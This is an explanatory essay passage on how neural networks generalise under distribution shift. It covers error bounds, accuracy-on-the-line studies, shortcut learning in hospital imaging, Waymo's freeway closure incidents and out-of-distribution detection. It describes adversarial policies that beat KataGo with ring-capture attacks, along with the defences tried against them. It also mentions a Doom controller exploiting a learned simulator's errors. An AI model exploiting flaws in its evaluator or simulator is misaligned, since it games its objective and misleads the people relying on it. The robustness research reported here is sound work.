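The old error is how often h is wrong on the training distribution, and the new error is how often it is wrong in the new conditions. The distance d between the two sets of conditions depends on how often pairs of rules in F give different answers. That rate can change between the old conditions and the new ones, and ½d is the largest change over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of old and new errors that any single rule in F achieves.

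The proof compares h with h\*, the rule with the lowest joint error. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than in the old conditions, where they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the limit.

Suppose a network has to sort objects into two classes, a set-up based on a demonstration in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An object's shape indicates the right class 85% of the time in all conditions. Its colour does so 98% of the time in the training data, but less often elsewhere. If errors in shape and colour are independent, the limit works out as follows:

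| New conditions | Rule | Old error | ½d | λ | Limit | True new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour right 90% of the time | colour | 2% | 5.6% | 12% | 19.6% | 10% |
| Colour right 90% of the time | shape | 15% | 5.6% | 12% | 32.6% | 15% |
| Colour right 2% of the time | colour | 2% | 67.2% | 30% | 99.2% | 98% |
| Colour right 2% of the time | shape | 15% | 67.2% | 30% | 112.2% | 15% |

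After the small change, the limit is useful for both rules. After the reversal, it is almost exact for the colour rule. For the shape rule, which is as accurate as before, it exceeds 100% and so gives no information. The distance and the joint error are the same for both rules, so the limit is always lower for the rule with the lower error in the old conditions, even if that rule is a shortcut.

The limit also becomes useless when old and new inputs are easy to tell apart. Ben-David and colleagues estimate distances by training a classifier to separate the two kinds of input, which doesn't require correct answers for the new ones. Suppose a rule in F can do this with an error rate of 10% on each kind. Comparing it with a rule that always gives the same answer shows that ½d is at least 80%, so the limit on the error rate is at least 80% too, while tossing a coin would be wrong only 50% of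 the time. Most networks could easily separate daytime driving videos from night-time ones, so the limit would guarantee nothing about driving at night, even for a network that does it well.

Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new conditions. If λ is large, no rule in the family does well in both sets of conditions, so we can't expect training on old data alone to produce one that does. Some training methods try to reduce the distance by making a network's codes for old and new inputs more similar. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that some of these methods do worse than ordinary training when the network can use background, gender or colour as a shortcut. They often match the shortcut features in the two sets of inputs instead of the features that determine the class.

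### Old and new accuracy on one line

In practice, accuracy often carries over much more regularly than this theory requires. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained image classifiers of many kinds and tested each in both familiar and new conditions. The new conditions included fresh collections of everyday photographs, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Most of the results fell close to a line:

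Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a network that scores 90% in familiar conditions scores 82% in new ones, and a network that scores 99% drops to 95%. All the networks lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the line had an R² of 0.995 on a newly collected test set. For 162 models on satellite images, the R² was 0.984. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed one line with an R² of 0.88, and networks trained from scratch followed another with an R² of 0.54.

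Larger networks, longer training and more data of the same kind moved networks along the line but not above it. Pretraining on other pictures sometimes produced a different line. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models' losses on different datasets. The pretraining data determined the trend, while model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect on it. These results support the view that breadth of data matters most for how much accuracy a network keeps when conditions change. Compute and better training still help, because moving up the line also raises accuracy in the new conditions.

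Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why a line appears. In their model, each class is a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates two such clouds. A change of conditions moves the clouds closer together, alters their spread and shifts them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the shift has little effect. The other changes affect all classifiers alike. The argument fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

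### Where the relation breaks

The same study found clear exceptions. In one task, networks detected tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. Networks that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on images from a new one. Strong data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, reduced this spread but did not remove it.

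An overall trend linking accuracy in old and new conditions can also hide failures on some of the new examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of related examples on which old accuracy no longer predicted new accuracy, and found such groups across widely used benchmarks. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average performance there was high.

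Suppose model A diagnoses 80% of patients correctly in a group that makes up three-quarters of the new hospital, and 98% of the rest. Model B diagnoses 82% of the first group correctly and 84% of the rest. A has the better average, 84.5% against 82.5%, but does worse for three-quarters of the patients. A search through enough groups will find some where the model with the better average does worse just by chance, so such a finding is stronger evidence when the patients in the group have something recognisable in common.

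Accuracy in new conditions can even fall as accuracy in familiar ones rises. In the demonstration with shapes and colours, the researchers raised the reliability of colour in the training data from 50% to 98%, and reversed what colour indicated in the test. Training accuracy rose towards 99%, while test accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout.

Reversals this complete are artificial, but pretrained models also rely on misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two vision-language models further on pictures with such cues. As the number of different cues in the training data grew, the models did better on pictures with cues they had not seen, but worse on ordinary pictures. The researchers suggest that shortcuts may have contributed to the models' scores on ordinary pictures.

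Small changes in wording can also lower accuracy, though the size of the drop varies widely. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), a language model's accuracy fell from 98% to 71% when the researchers rephrased the prompts for one task, but only from 97% to 96% when they made the prompts for another task longer.

### The blind spot of Go programs

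An opponent who searches for a program's weaknesses creates the kind of shift that Miller's theory excludes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

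The attacker won every game against KataGo without search and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

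In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network makes this error because it may count liberties by passing partial totals from each stone to its neighbours. This works for groups that branch like a tree, but in a ring the network can count the same liberties repeatedly as the totals go round. Breaking the ring consistently removed the error, even when the other tactical features of the position stayed the same. Wu estimated that large vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so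 training put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated rule.

Wu, who was over 70% confident in this general explanation, attributed the weakness partly to convolutional networks, whose layers pass information only between nearby points. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that part of the explanation by training a Go program based on a transformer, and found that it had the same weakness. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore such positions.

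KataGo's developers had already begun adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker then lost all 50 games in one test, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions and two other defences:

| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
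| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | trick involving two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits, and each defended program learned to beat the attackers it had trained against. But it still lost to slightly different rings, which people find no harder to defend against, so it had not learned a general way of handling rings. Extra search reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

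Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work as a defense. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. As of late 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's vulnerability among the known flaws of Go programs like it.

### Waymo's driverless cars

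Waymo's driverless taxis have a good record on average but have repeatedly had trouble in one uncommon situation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

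On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that similar incidents in April and May had led to a recall of nearly 3,900 cars, and that the November incidents happened despite corrective measures. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November.

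The recall notices attribute the problem to the driving software. None of these reports establishes that a learned world model caused it, so the case is evidence about what can be learned from averages, not about how neural networks fail.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did. But Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the study covered 2021 to 2024, when the cars drove mostly on city streets and not on highways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025. Results also differed between cities. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs'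 *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

Crash statistics also leave out the closure incidents, because no car hit anything. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the averages are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the recorded miles come from earlier versions.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

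A system that recognised unfamiliar conditions could slow down or ask for help. The simplest detector flags an input when the network's confidence in its answer is low. To test a detector, researchers can set its threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones pass. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021), 37% of ordinary unfamiliar pictures passed. The figure rose to 74% when the unfamiliar pictures shared a misleading feature with the training pictures, such as a background, which the network was likely to use as a shortcut.

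More accurate networks are not always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard older network, then declined slightly. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from predicting errors. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested 50 networks on radar images and found that the share of images identified as familiar was clearly related to a network's accuracy on only one of the test sets.

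Prediction loss can also be misleading. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), the version of a model with the best accuracy on unfamiliar data had one of the worst perplexities, a measure that rises with the loss. This happens because a few very confident errors can make the average loss high even when most answers are correct. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 in 90% of cases and 0.001 in the rest, while another gives it 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest. The first model is right more often, but its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the second.

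Other methods are better at predicting when accuracy will drop. *ALSA* (2025) estimates a network's accuracy in new conditions from its raw output scores, without knowing the correct answers. Its average error stayed below 10 percentage points on every dataset tested. In the study of altered prompts, the researchers used internal features that cause the model's behaviour to predict which answers would be correct. One such method gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 tests.

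No method of this kind can be reliable in all conditions, because the right answers can change while the inputs stay the same. For example, if a road authority gave an existing sign a new meaning, videos of the sign would still look familiar.

### What a safety test can certify

A low error on a randomly drawn test set shows only that the network will do well on other cases from the same distribution. Suppose one trip in 10,000 passes a construction closure. A random test of 10,000 trips has a 37% chance of including none. Even if the network failed at every closure, its overall success rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Such failures are plausible because a network with limited capacity does best by leaving out rare facts.

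Testers can collect the rare cases deliberately, as FlipTest does with scenes near a physical boundary. If a system handles 300 independently chosen closures without failing, testers can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 1% of closures of that kind. Finding 300 closures by random sampling would take about three million trips. But the result applies only to the kinds of closure tested. The Go programs passed tests on known rings and failed on new ones, so testers also need to search for failures, for example by training an attacker.

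Optimists can point out that the people who attacked the Go program needed a lot of computation and many games against it, whereas weather and roadworks are not designed to exploit a car's weaknesses. Miller and colleagues found that networks that are more accurate in familiar conditions are usually also more accurate after natural changes like these. On this view, developers should keep raising average accuracy, broaden the training data and fix rare failures as they find them. Waymo's record suggests that a system can prevent many injuries before all its rare failures have been fixed.

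Sceptics reply that natural changes also expose shortcuts, as happened at the new hospitals, and that fixing known failures may leave similar ones in place. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers cannot make a program robust in Go, where the rules are fixed and the program far surpasses people, they will probably find it harder in open-ended tasks. Reimer says that being somewhat safer than human drivers is not enough for robotaxis to expand.

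The two readings differ over how often a network will be used in conditions that target its weaknesses. This can happen without a hostile opponent. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned simulation of *Doom*, and the controller exploited the simulation's errors. Testers therefore need to measure the accuracy of a world model used in planning on the actions the planner chooses, as well as on ordinary data.
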